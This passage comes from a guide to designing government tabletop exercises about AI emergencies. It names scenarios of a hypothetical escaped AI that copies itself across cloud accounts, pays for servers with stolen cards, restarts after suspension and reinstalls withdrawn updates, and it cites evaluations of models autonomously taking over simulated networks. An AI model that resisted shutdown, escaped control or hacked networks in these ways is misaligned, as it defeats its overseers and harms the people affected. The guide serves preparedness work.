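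Suppose the agency writes a sheet in December 2026 for its escaped-model scenario, which opens the following March. It can take some lines from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, by routes that nobody had planted for them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The agency can take a limit on the model's abilities from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none in the top category, "Elite".

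| Question | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What can it break into? | A well-secured company network with no active defenders | Measured. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs, with its safeguards off and a head start from a set-up error. |
| How fast? | At least five hours per network | Measured, from the fastest run. |
| At what cost? | About $50 of computing at best | Estimated for the same run. |
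| How fast can it copy itself? | Just over two hours per copy | Calculated, for one terabyte of files sent at one gigabit per second. |
| How does it pay for servers? | With stolen cards, until somebody notices | Assumed. Human fraudsters do this. |
| How persuasive is it? | It can fool a stranger by email but can't talk an official into disobeying an order | Assumed. |
| What can't it break into? | The cloud companies' own control systems | Assumed. GPT-6 Astra's failure on Elite challenges offers some support. |
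| What does it depend on? | Hardware, so closing an account stops the copy running there | Known from how cloud servers work. |

The measured lines are the least likely to cause an argument, but players will depend more on the assumed ones, especially the limits on persuasion and on access to the cloud companies. Because Zero Energy had no security team watching, the sheet also doesn't show what happens when players call one in, which is probably the first thing they will do. The designer has to invent the result, and should use a different one in a second run to see whether the players' decisions change.

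At $50 a network, an AI could attack a hundred networks for $5,000, so a plan that relies on the AI running out of money is unlikely to work.

### How quickly the sheet goes out of date

The AI Security Institute's tests during 2026 show how soon a sheet like this needs replacing. The starting point is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Results for a newer version of the same model appear in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

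| Date in 2026 | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | Mythos Preview finishes in 3 of 10 attempts. |
| April | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview does not finish. |
| May | The Last Ones | The newer version finishes in 6 of 10 attempts. |
| May | Cooling Tower | The newer version finishes in 3 of 10 attempts. |
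| December | Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeed in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. |

An agency that wrote its sheet in April might have listed "can't attack industrial equipment" among the limits. That line would have been out of date about a month later, and the case for it was weak even in April. The institute had pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

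A scenario set in the future needs a larger allowance. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would be about six times longer after 12 months and 14 times longer after 18, which is how far ahead Day After stories are set. The institute stresses that the trend is not a prediction. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that the institute could no longer measure their limits precisely.

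Every line of the sheet describing the AI system should give a date, the name of the model and the test conditions, and somebody should check the sheet again in the week before the session. Organisers who spread their runs over several months should freeze the sheet when comparing options, so that every group plays against the same AI, and update it when looking for unknown problems, so that later groups don't play against an obsolete one.

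### Language models as players

A language model can play the AI or any other role in the exercise. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, describes one system built for this. Users can make any move they like, and the software responds in words and adds new injects as the game goes on. The main attraction of using a model is that a team able to gather human players for three runs might be able to do three hundred.

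It is unclear whether runs played by models resemble anything real. The 2024 experiment that found differences between models and national security experts used models that are now far out of date. Two more recent exercises are more informative about what affects how a model plays.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which George Mason University's National Security Institute had a model play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model was an off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old at the time. Its prompt weighted the main Russian institutions, with Putin's regime highest, and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. Over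 five turns, the model produced one national decision at a time, while the NATO players had 30 minutes to agree on theirs by majority. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The model gave the attachés dilemmas. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded by sending armed coast guard ships, protesting to the UN Security Council, banning Arctic crude exports, releasing staged footage and beginning underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some players wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised the model's mixture of pressure and deniability.

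They also found the model's Russia too calm. It never made a nuclear threat, and it raised the pressure in small steps almost regardless of what NATO did. The model also made factual mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety treaty that does not provide for such zones, which the Latvian attaché noticed during play, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

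This was one game, and no human team played Russia for comparison. The calm may have come from the prompt, which penalised escalation, or from the model's training text. Wolfe thinks both contributed. The report recommends making the model list the alternatives it rejected each turn and explain why. That would help a gamemaster catch mistakes, though the stated reasons may not be what produced the move.

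League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the game's setup rather than the model. Language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. When both sides set their own aims, they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. The designers then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again backed down, without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

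League and Dawson had expected nuclear use much sooner. In Kenneth Payne's simulations, models used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Other analysts blame such results on training text full of writing about deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson suspect the objective is the cause, but they played each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also started without set goals and could make any move instead of choosing from a menu.

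Somebody could separate those two differences with four versions of the game.

| | Free choice of moves | Menu of moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Players set their own goals** | Version A | Version B |
| **Designers set Red's goal** | Version C | Version D |

If C and D go nuclear much more often than A and B, the goal matters. If B and D do so much more often than A and C, the menu matters. Twenty runs of each would make 80 in all, which is realistic for language models but not for groups of officials. The answer would apply only to the models tested, so the team would have to repeat the work for the next ones.

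A language model trained to behave well is only acting when it plays a dangerous AI, even though it is an AI itself, and it has probably learned the part from novels and from papers about AI risk. The experts on Russia could tell that the model's Russia was too calm, but nobody has the experience to judge a model's version of an escaped AI in the same way. A designer who uses a model anyway should try several objectives in the prompt and discard any conclusion that depends on the wording.

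The model should also be limited to writing text. After the July incident in which its agents acted against real people, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its control of internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran. Few exercise teams could match those safeguards, so a member of the control cell should read each of the model's moves and apply it to the fictional world by hand.

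### When the AI is more capable than anyone who could play it

Adler played an AI that became more capable every round, and he writes that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. Every human player has this limitation, and so does a present-day language model standing in for a future one.

If a person playing a superintelligent AI defeats the government, an actual superintelligence probably would too, provided that the capability sheet is right and the rulings were fair. If the person loses, the organisers learn much less, because a superintelligence might have found a move that the person missed. A report on the exercise should therefore describe a government victory as a win against that player, not as evidence that the plan would hold against a superintelligence.

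Designers can partly make up for a human player's being less capable than the AI by giving that player better information. The other players write down their orders, and the AI's player reads them before moving. This is a simple way to imitate an opponent who is very good at predicting people or reading their messages. It can overstate the AI's advantage, so the control cell should give the other players some way to keep a secret, such as a meeting without phones.

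Extra thinking time can help people play an AI more capable than they are. Three experts could spend an hour on the AI's move, while the players representing the government have ten minutes to respond. The experts could also consult a language model, which may already know more about hacking than any of them.

The control cell can also grant the AI a result without explaining the method. It might announce that the AI has been reading the ministry's email for a week and that nobody knows how. The players then practise deciding without an explanation, as they might have to in reality. But they can't discover a defence against a method that the control cell hasn't specified, and the designer has in effect gone back to a script.

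Physical limits are more reliable because they apply however capable the AI is. It still needs chips and electricity, and a terabyte takes over two hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A superintelligence might find a faster connection or shrink the files, so the control cell should apply the two-hour minimum only when a full terabyte crosses that connection.

For many exercises, the simplest approach is to set the story earlier, when a person can still play the AI credibly. The agency's scenario could begin the week the developer's engineers first notice the model testing its internet access, instead of nine days after it has left.

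## Writing injects and seeing how they steer the outcome

Players never see the capability sheet. They learn most of what they know about the AI and the emergency from injects, so whoever writes the injects can determine the outcome without meaning to.

### The events list

In FEMA's *HSEEP Manual*, each entry on an events list has ten items: a number, the time in the story, the type of event, the means of delivery, the sender, the recipient, the message, the expected response, the objective it serves, and notes. There are three types of event. Staff send an ordinary inject at its set time. They hold a contingency inject in reserve and use it only if players have not done something the exercise depends on. An expected action is a note of what players should do and when, rather than a message. One member of the control staff manages the list and decides whether to use the contingency injects.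 If players act sooner than expected, staff write down the time and let them carry on.

FEMA intends the list for functional exercises and others in which staff carry out real tasks. For tabletop exercises, FEMA gives the facilitator a guide to the main issues instead. A list is still worth writing for these, because the designer has to state the purpose of each message.

The course materials *HSEEP Reference Material* (2022) include a sample list of injects for a tornado exercise. At 8:01 the control staff, speaking as the fire department, radio the Red Cross to say that the tornado has affected 84 buildings, then give the number as 16 in the next sentence. Players would waste time on the contradiction or take it for a clue. The expected response is to "identify ways to address the needs and to support response", which almost any conversation would satisfy.

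A planner could make that entry more specific by looking up what the Red Cross is supposed to do after a tornado. Nobody can look up the right response to an unprecedented incident, so the column should name a decision and leave the answer open, as in "decide who leads" rather than "hand the lead to the cyber agency".

### A list for the hospital scenario

The list below is for a two-hour tabletop exercise meant to find unknown problems. The exercise has 10 minutes for the briefing, 90 for play and 20 for discussion.

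| No. | Minute | Story time | Sender and recipient | Message | Decision it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Wednesday, 10 a.m. | A hospital pharmacist phones the health ministry | Two hospitals have run out of a blood thinner, and their orders have disappeared. | Who finds out why |
| 2 | 20 | Wednesday, 3 p.m. | A drug wholesaler emails the health ministry | We have plenty in stock. The hospitals' ordering software cancelled the orders. | Whether to warn other hospitals yet |
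| 3 | 32 | Thursday, 9 a.m. | A hospital's IT manager phones the cyber agency | We suspended the ordering agent last night. This morning it was running again. | Which body leads |
| 4 | 44 | Thursday, 11 a.m. | A cloud company emails the cyber agency | One hospital sent out an unusual amount of data overnight. | Whether to take people off the shortage to investigate |
| 5 | 55 | Thursday, 4 p.m. | The software company's lawyer phones the health ministry | We can try to withdraw the update tonight, but we want a written instruction from the government. | Who can sign it, and under what power |
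| 6 | 67 | Friday, 8 a.m. | A hospital director phones the health ministry | Eleven hospitals are short of drugs and a patient has died. | Whether to move drugs between hospitals, and on whose order |
| 7 | 78 | Friday, 11 a.m. | The software company's chief engineer phones the cyber agency | The withdrawal failed. The agents put the update back. | Whether to disconnect the agents, and where |
| 8 | 90 | Friday, 2 p.m. | A foreign health ministry emails its counterpart | Forty of our hospitals use the same agent. What should we tell them? | What to share, and who approves it |

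The control cell also has two injects in reserve. If nobody has taken the lead by minute 50, the prime minister's office rings to ask whom it should invite to a meeting. If nobody has mentioned manual ordering by minute 75, a retired pharmacist offers to teach hospital staff how to do it.

Inject 4 is harmless because the data was a routine backup. The control cell will confirm this to anyone who calls the hospital.

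### How an inject can decide the outcome

This first draft steers the players in five ways, some of them easy to miss. In inject 2, the wholesaler tells the players that software caused the shortage, which should be one of the hardest things to work out in the crisis. A better message would say only that the wholesaler has stock and that the hospitals cancelled their orders in the usual way. The European Day After sessions run by Shamir and colleagues used a story about criminals exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model. A cabinet that knows this already knows whom to pursue and which developer to call.

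A facilitator can steer players by listing their options. If she follows inject 7 by asking whether to disconnect all 300 hospitals, the eleven with shortages, or none, the players will probably pick one of the three. They may not think to ask the wholesalers to ignore the cancellations and deliver the drugs, which would end the shortage without changing anything about the AI.

In inject 6 the players get a phone call about a patient's death, whether they told every hospital on Wednesday to order by hand or spent the day arguing. Players who see every measure fail will probably ask for stronger powers, and the after-action report will then recommend them.

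The list also jumps from four on Thursday afternoon to eight on Friday morning. Delivery vans could have reached most of the hospitals in those sixteen hours, but players who resume on Friday never get to decide whether to send them. The facilitator should therefore ask what they want done overnight.

Finally, the control cell can withhold information that a real official could get. The players are bound to ask which hospitals use the agent. If nobody has prepared a list, the control cell will be tempted to answer that none exists, and the agency will conclude that it needs a national register. But the software company invoices all 300 hospitals and could probably email the list within an hour. The exercise would not have shown that a register is needed, though one might still be worth having in case a company refuses to share its list or has gone bankrupt.

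### What the Robot Insurgency players were told

RAND's Robot Insurgency has two main injects, the briefings that open its two turns. The opening briefing describes a cyberattack that killed 26 people but not who was behind it. Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. Those who suspected China called the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which the government could hardly do while mobilising against it.

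That conflict is probably the most useful result of the four runs, and it came largely from the players. The script introduced the suspects by mentioning "implicated state actors" and AI agents in its first turn, and it included a prompt to discuss who was responsible. But the players apparently worked out for themselves that preparing for one suspect would get in the way of dealing with another.

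The second briefing steers players much more strongly, because it reveals the cause, worsens the crisis and skips a week together. By then, the AI agents responsible have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Many players concluded that the government must build its defences before such a crisis, because agents that had spread so far might be nearly impossible to fight. That may well be right, but the script had skipped the week in which the players could have tried to contain the agents.

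The table separates what the script supplied from what players seem to have added.

| What the script did | What players asked for | What players added |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld the attacker's identity | A way to trace AI agents to their owner | The point that the responses to different culprits conflict |
| Had the government consider shutting down digital systems | A way to shut down only the riskiest machines | Doubts that the government could do it, partly because many robots are imported |
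| Let the agents spread worldwide in a week | Backups for finance, food and health care | A warning, in one run, that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications too |
| Gave the AI no known motive and had it stay silent | A study of what a rogue AI might want | Rules of engagement for an opponent that lives in computer networks |
| Caused deaths and disruption at home | Public messages, in two runs | A dispute over whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves |

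In the first four rows, players asked for roughly what the script had taken away. Such requests can still be reasonable, since Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had attacked it in July 2026. But if the script had let the government identify the attacker within an hour, players would have asked for different things, so their requests are weak evidence of which need matters most.

Four groups who hear the same briefing will agree on whatever it makes obvious, so points that came up in all four runs may not deserve the most weight. A point that came up in only one run is more likely to have come from the players, though it may also be one player's preoccupation.

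RAND made small changes to the story and options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible when the aim is to find unknown problems, but Smith and colleagues don't say what changed or when, so readers can't tell whether a difference between two runs came from the players or the script. They also don't print the prepared options, which makes it harder to tell which ideas were the players' own.

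Their plans for later runs are more promising. Some players may be able to trace the attack quickly, and others may play a version in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If groups that can trace the attack give much the same advice as groups that can't, tracing matters less than the first four groups thought.

### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

In the second inject of Two Moonshots, RAND's scenario about China's $200 billion programme, an American company claims to have reached AGI first and asks for direct government support. Predd and colleagues report that players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and looked for ways to give AI companies government data, some of it classified. The company's request steers players towards these responses because it starts a discussion about which kinds of support to give. If the company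 had instead asked the government to inspect its model, or offered to stop work for three months, the players might have spent the hour discussing inspections or how to use the pause.

Players drew opposite conclusions from the same briefing, so the script can't fully explain the outcome. Besides splitting over whether to race China, they disagreed about how long the government had to act, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI means.

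In Viral Uplift, a virus that AI helped create is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top need, and also wanted to monitor the spread of such weapons. Again, the recommendations closely follow the story, since a pandemic makes early warning look valuable and a race for weapons makes monitoring look valuable. Players might have put screening DNA orders first if the story had been about an attempt that failed because a laboratory refused to make the DNA.

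The script seems to have had less influence on whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The story supports either policy, since it includes both a dangerous model and dangerous users.

Players in all three scenarios wanted the government to know more. They asked for fast analysis of AI models in Robot Insurgency, a better understanding of AI progress at home and abroad in Two Moonshots, and surveillance in Viral Uplift. Because the request recurred across scenarios, the story of any one of them can't explain it. But the players' role might, since they were always advisers who had to respond to a crisis after a short briefing, and people in that position usually want more information.

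Girven calls the exercises a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. The three reports cover 20 runs, but RAND says it has held hundreds. Hundreds of runs are enough to learn a good deal about how injects steer the outcome, if RAND varies the injects deliberately and records each change.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case of a steered exercise is Millennium Challenge, which U.S. Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres by some of its 13,500 participants. The scenario was set in 2007, and the American side, Blue, was to try out new ideas for winning a war quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red. A few days before the exercise began, General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told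 reporters that Red could win.

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains why he struck first. Blue had sent his side, Red, eight demands with a deadline of 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks, and more American ships were entering the Gulf. He knew Blue could intercept electronic messages, so Red used couriers for its most sensitive orders and flashing lights from control towers to direct its aircraft.

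Red then fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, reports that the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. Kernan had the control staff refloat them. According to Van Riper, the official ruling was that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship. He says the staff set the losses by working out the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on.

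Van Riper's report also lists what the control staff refused or imposed, with their reasons.

| Date in 2002 | What Red planned | What the control staff did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 July | To lay mines and fire on American ships as they arrived | Jumped the story forward 17 days, with Blue's first forces already in the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval |
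| 27 July | To have terrorists shoot down a civilian aircraft in American military service | Refused to release the inject | The computer running Blue's deployment schedule could not stop or change it |
| 29 July | To use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | Refused | It did not fit the character of Red's commander |
| 29 July | To position its own forces | Gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could attack them | Blue had not yet prepared the way for its landings |
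| 5 August | To defend four islands | Had the troops on two of them surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | To keep its commander hidden | Scripted his location each day until his planned death | Blue could not find him |

Zenko writes that Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. Van Riper concluded that the outcome was "preordained from at least 31 July".

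Kernan defended the exercise at a Pentagon briefing in September, transcribed in Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise. The military could spare the transport aircraft for only 36 hours because it needed them for real operations, so Blue could not wait for the nerve gas to clear, as it would have in a real war. Kernan also said the fleet's losses were partly an accident of the set-up. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the software put the simulated fleet in the same place, although the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences, which had begun firing on commercial traffic.

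Kernan's explanation weakens the popular story that Van Riper proved speedboats could sink the US Navy. The faulty defences may have mattered less than the ships' positions. An expert who reviewed the losses for Van Riper's report discounted every hit from an air-launched missile, because the software had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting those missiles down. He found that only one more ship would have survived. But nobody seems to have rerun the attack with the fleet farther out, so the exercise doesn't show how that attack would have gone.

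The time limits also justify some of the interference. With thousands of troops waiting and the aircraft due back, ending the exercise after ten minutes would have wasted a lot of money and training. But Kernan also insisted, "We did not preconceive anything", and his own command, U.S. Joint Forces Command, later contradicted him. Zenko quotes its final report, which concedes that Red's freedom shrank until "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. The report's opening calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

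Organisers can refloat a fleet to give troops their training, but they can't count the resulting victory as evidence for the concepts they were testing. Kernan was fairly careful about this at the September briefing, where he put forward only two of the four main concepts and said that another, effects-based operations, "ain't ready yet". According to Zenko, however, senior officials told the press that the exercise had validated every major concept.

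Van Riper's account has limits too. He was a known sceptic of the ideas under test and saw the exercise only from Red's side. He complained that Blue made almost no use of propaganda or other information operations. The control staff told him afterwards that Blue had made many such efforts but that, for some reason, nobody had passed these injects on to Red.

The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. In it, he rated how much each restriction damaged the assessment, from minimal to very significant. He thought the rule changes for night fighting did little harm, but that the loss of a thinking opponent after 29 July did a great deal. An AI exercise could keep a similar log, in which the control cell records every refusal and forced result, and which findings each one affects.

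The same temptation arises in much smaller exercises. If, at minute 40, the players in the hospital scenario persuade the wholesalers to ignore the cancellations, the control cell still has five injects to send and an hour to fill, so it could easily announce that the agents have found a way round this.

### Testing an events list for steering

The easiest way to test whether injects steer the outcome is to write down the expected results before anybody plays. Massachusetts publishes a blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* with separate boxes for the expected action, expected outcome, expected time and actual time. The designer can fill in the expected entries and give a copy to someone outside the team. If players surprise the designer several times, the list probably left them some freedom.

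A lack of surprises is harder to interpret, because the designer may simply know the players well. It helps to have someone who knows neither the players nor the sponsor guess the recommendations from the events list alone. Someone who read only the two Robot Insurgency briefings would probably have predicted the requests for tracing and shutdown, but not the argument over citizens destroying machines. Recommendations that an outsider can predict this way should carry less weight in the after-action report.

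A stronger test is to remove or reword one inject in randomly chosen runs. The hospital exercise could use the original inject 2 in half its runs and the vaguer version in the other half. If only the groups with the original version call in the cyber agency on Wednesday, then the wholesaler's sentence caused that decision.

This takes more runs than most organisers can hold. Suppose an organiser holds ten runs, five with each version, and five groups call in the agency. If the wording makes no difference, the chance that all five saw the original is 1 in 252, but the chance that at least four of them did is about 1 in 10. Ten runs can therefore reveal an inject that almost determines the decision, but not one that has only a small effect. RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times, so it could already have tested one inject this way.

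The harmless inject tests whether players connect messages that are unrelated. Players tend to do this in an exercise because they know somebody wrote every message for a reason, whereas in an ordinary week a cyber agency receives plenty of alerts that mean nothing. If most groups treat the hospital's overnight backup as part of the attack without ringing the hospital, the organisers should be wary of other links that players drew between injects. Telling players in the briefing that some messages may be irrelevant makes the test fairer and the exercise more like real work.

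The list also needs an ending in which the players succeed. For the hospital scenario, the designer could decide in advance that nobody dies if, by Thursday evening, all the hospitals are ordering by hand or the wholesalers are ignoring cancellations. In that case, Inject 6 becomes a call from a hospital director who is short of staff but has her drugs. Humans easily won one of the two AI Futures Project games described earlier, which suggests that players can succeed even against a powerful AI without spoiling the exercise. If no group reaches the good ending in ten runs, either the problem is very hard or the designer has made the conditions too strict, and the notes should show how close the groups came.

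### When steering is legitimate

Trainers deliberately use injects to steer players. If twelve duty officers need to practise asking a judge for an order to close a cloud account, each has to reach the point of asking. A trainee who starts ringing newspapers instead needs a phone call to bring him back. FEMA describes contingency injects as another chance to meet the exercise's objectives. Riecker, in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, writes that he has often made them up on the spot to steer players "down the right path". He has also had chief executives prod players by ringing them, as themselves but on his instructions.

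When an exercise is meant to find unknown problems, the same phone call can hide one. Suppose no one in the hospital exercise thinks of ordering by hand, and the retired pharmacist rings at minute 75. The players accept her offer, and the notetaker records that they restored manual ordering on Friday morning, but not the more important finding that none of them had thought of it. The control cell can still use the inject, because the players may learn from the rest of the session, but the notetaker should first record that they hadn't thought of ordering by hand.

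Organisers may also need to reach a later stage of the crisis, as Kernan did. A tabletop exercise is easier to reset than a live one because no aircraft have to be sent back. Kernan told reporters that he would prefer to do most such experiments in simulation, where staff can stop, reset and try again. If the players solve the hospital crisis at minute 40, the facilitator can tell them so, let them explain their solution, and record it. She can then ask them to suppose that the wholesalers had refused, and carry on from inject 5. The after-action report should give the success first and describe everything after the reset as a separate run.

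## Ruling on moves and drawing conclusions from runs

A facilitator can tell players that they have solved a crisis only after someone rules that their plan worked. In the escaped-model session from the first section, the players had three cloud companies close the model's accounts at once. The control cell ruled that two copies stopped and a third appeared abroad, so everyone began the closing discussion believing that closing accounts was not enough. A different control cell could have ruled that the same move ended the crisis.

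### One move under three methods

Under fixed rules, the designers write down the result of each kind of move before play. The model needs just over two hours to copy itself, so the rule might be that closing an account stops the copy running there, but that another copy exists elsewhere if the model had at least two hours' warning. If the players spend three hours of story time debating by email, which the model can read, a copy survives, as it would for any other group that took as long. But the control cell may have no rule for a sensible move such as asking the companies to slow the accounts' connections before closing them.

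Under expert judgment, the control cell asks someone who knows the subject. A specialist in computer intrusions might rule that a copy of the model survives, because an intruder with nine days to prepare would have hidden one in another country. She could rule on the slowed connections just as quickly. Another specialist might disagree and rule that the model had kept to three copies, because every extra copy raises the risk of discovery.

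Argued probabilities is a method common in what designers call matrix games. Players say what they want to happen and why, and others give reasons against it. The control cell turns the arguments into a probability and rolls a die. Suppose it starts at 50%, adds ten points for each good reason in favor and subtracts ten for each good reason against. The players argue that no copy of the model will survive, because the companies will all act in the same minute and nobody has seen a fourth account. The AI's player replies that the model had nine days to prepare, that it could read their email, and that nobody has checked providers abroad. Two reasons for and three against bring the probability to 40%. The players need 4 or less on a ten-sided die, but the control cell rolls a 7, so a copy survives.

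| Method | What another control cell needs to reach the same ruling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The rules and the time of the order | Players make moves that the rules do not cover. |
| Expert judgment | The same expert | Nobody can check her reasoning unless she writes it down. |
| Argued probabilities | The arguments, the starting figure and the die roll | Good debaters get better odds. |

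The die also makes groups harder to compare, because two groups that make the same decision can face different consequences. Organisers can avoid this by rolling once before the first run and using that roll for every group.

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) note that the facilitator of a simple tabletop exercise can rule on everything alone. A separate group of adjudicators requires more resources but can prevent players from doubting the facilitator's fairness.

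### Why expert judgment needs past cases

In an ordinary exercise, people with experience can correct a bad ruling. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College gives an example in an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how professional military games fail. In a large student game, the players commanding the air forces kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually found that the computer model gave their aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. The players noticed the mistake because they knew roughly what their aircraft could do. Players in an AI exercise couldn't have noticed a similar mistake in the chance that an escaped model keeps a spare copy, because no such incident has ever happened.

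Fixed rules and expert rulings are both guesses when an incident has no precedent, but a reader can see a written rule, dispute it, and work out what would have happened under a different one. An expert's spoken ruling may leave no record except its result. Players are also less likely to challenge it, since the organisers invited the expert for her greater knowledge. If she rules in every run, ten runs with the same outcome may reflect only her opinion.

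Rubel calls it a "hand wave" when umpires let something happen without working out whether it could. He accepts that they sometimes have to do this in games about capabilities that do not exist yet, as long as they keep track of their assumptions. An AI exercise could go further by having two experts write down their rulings before they confer. When they disagree, the control cell picks one ruling and logs both, and an analyst can later ask whether the other ruling would have changed the group's main decisions.

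### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising*, the role-play mentioned earlier, relies heavily on facilitators' judgment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players. The usual teams are the United States, China and technology companies from both countries, all trying to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

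A turn covers two years. Each team commits to two policy actions it has invented and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, using die rolls, judgment and the teams' scores for soft, hard and cyber power. If a team reaches the most advanced AI, a die roll usually determines whether that AI is safe.

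The evidence comes from the three senior facilitators, who also designed the game. Each listed answers to three questions, including which storylines kept recurring. They then sorted the answers into groups in a session led by a colleague who had not run the games. The table lists some of the patterns they reported and the parts of the design that may have helped produce them.

| Pattern | What the design contributed |
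|---|---|
| Companies move faster than governments can regulate, and global stability falls. | The designers had companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. |
| Full nationalisation of AI companies is easier in China than in the United States. | American attempts have to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or the courts. |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from finishing. | The game is implicitly zero-sum. |
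| In the few games with an agreement to slow down or work together, somebody often cheats. | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply. |
| No team delays its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. | Teams have victory conditions, but facilitators explicitly offered a delay in almost all games. |

The first two patterns are weak evidence about the world, because the designers put them into the rules. They may still be right, and a game meant mainly for teaching can reasonably include what its designers believe. The last pattern is more informative, because none of the players waited, even though they were free to and many of them knew about AI safety and spoke up for it during play.

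Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. The facilitators completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the remaining evidence relies on memory. The facilitators regularly compared notes, so their three accounts are not independent. They also differed slightly in their rulings on matters such as nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI. Most players came from European and North American groups interested in AI. The team would like others to build and run their own games so that they can compare the results.

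The facilitators also say that running the game made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI. Their change of mind is weak evidence that the danger is greater, because their own rulings helped produce those conflicts. However, they also made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, to give players a sense of how quickly things might change, and the faster version matched real events surprisingly well.

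### Common faults and how they show

Weuve and colleagues, from the Naval War College and the research organisation CNA, call a game healthy if it meets its objectives and call anything that prevents this a pathology. They list how each part of a game can fail, from objectives and scenario to players and analysis. Their framework has stayed in use, and the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) cites it in describing early struggles with cyber wargames. The table applies some of these faults to an AI exercise.

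| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The control cell rules without recording why. | An analyst cannot explain from the notes why a copy of the model survived. |
| Players lack information that real officials would have. | They ask which hospitals use an agent, and the facilitator tells them not to get into details. |
| The story jumps ahead. | The next turn assumes orders that nobody gave. |
| Players learn the game instead of the problem. | They act when the facilitator's behaviour tells them that something is coming. |
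| The control cell cannot keep up. | A message reports that an account has closed, but the map on the wall still shows it as open. |
| The organisers declare victory. | The report announces that the exercise "validated" the plan. |

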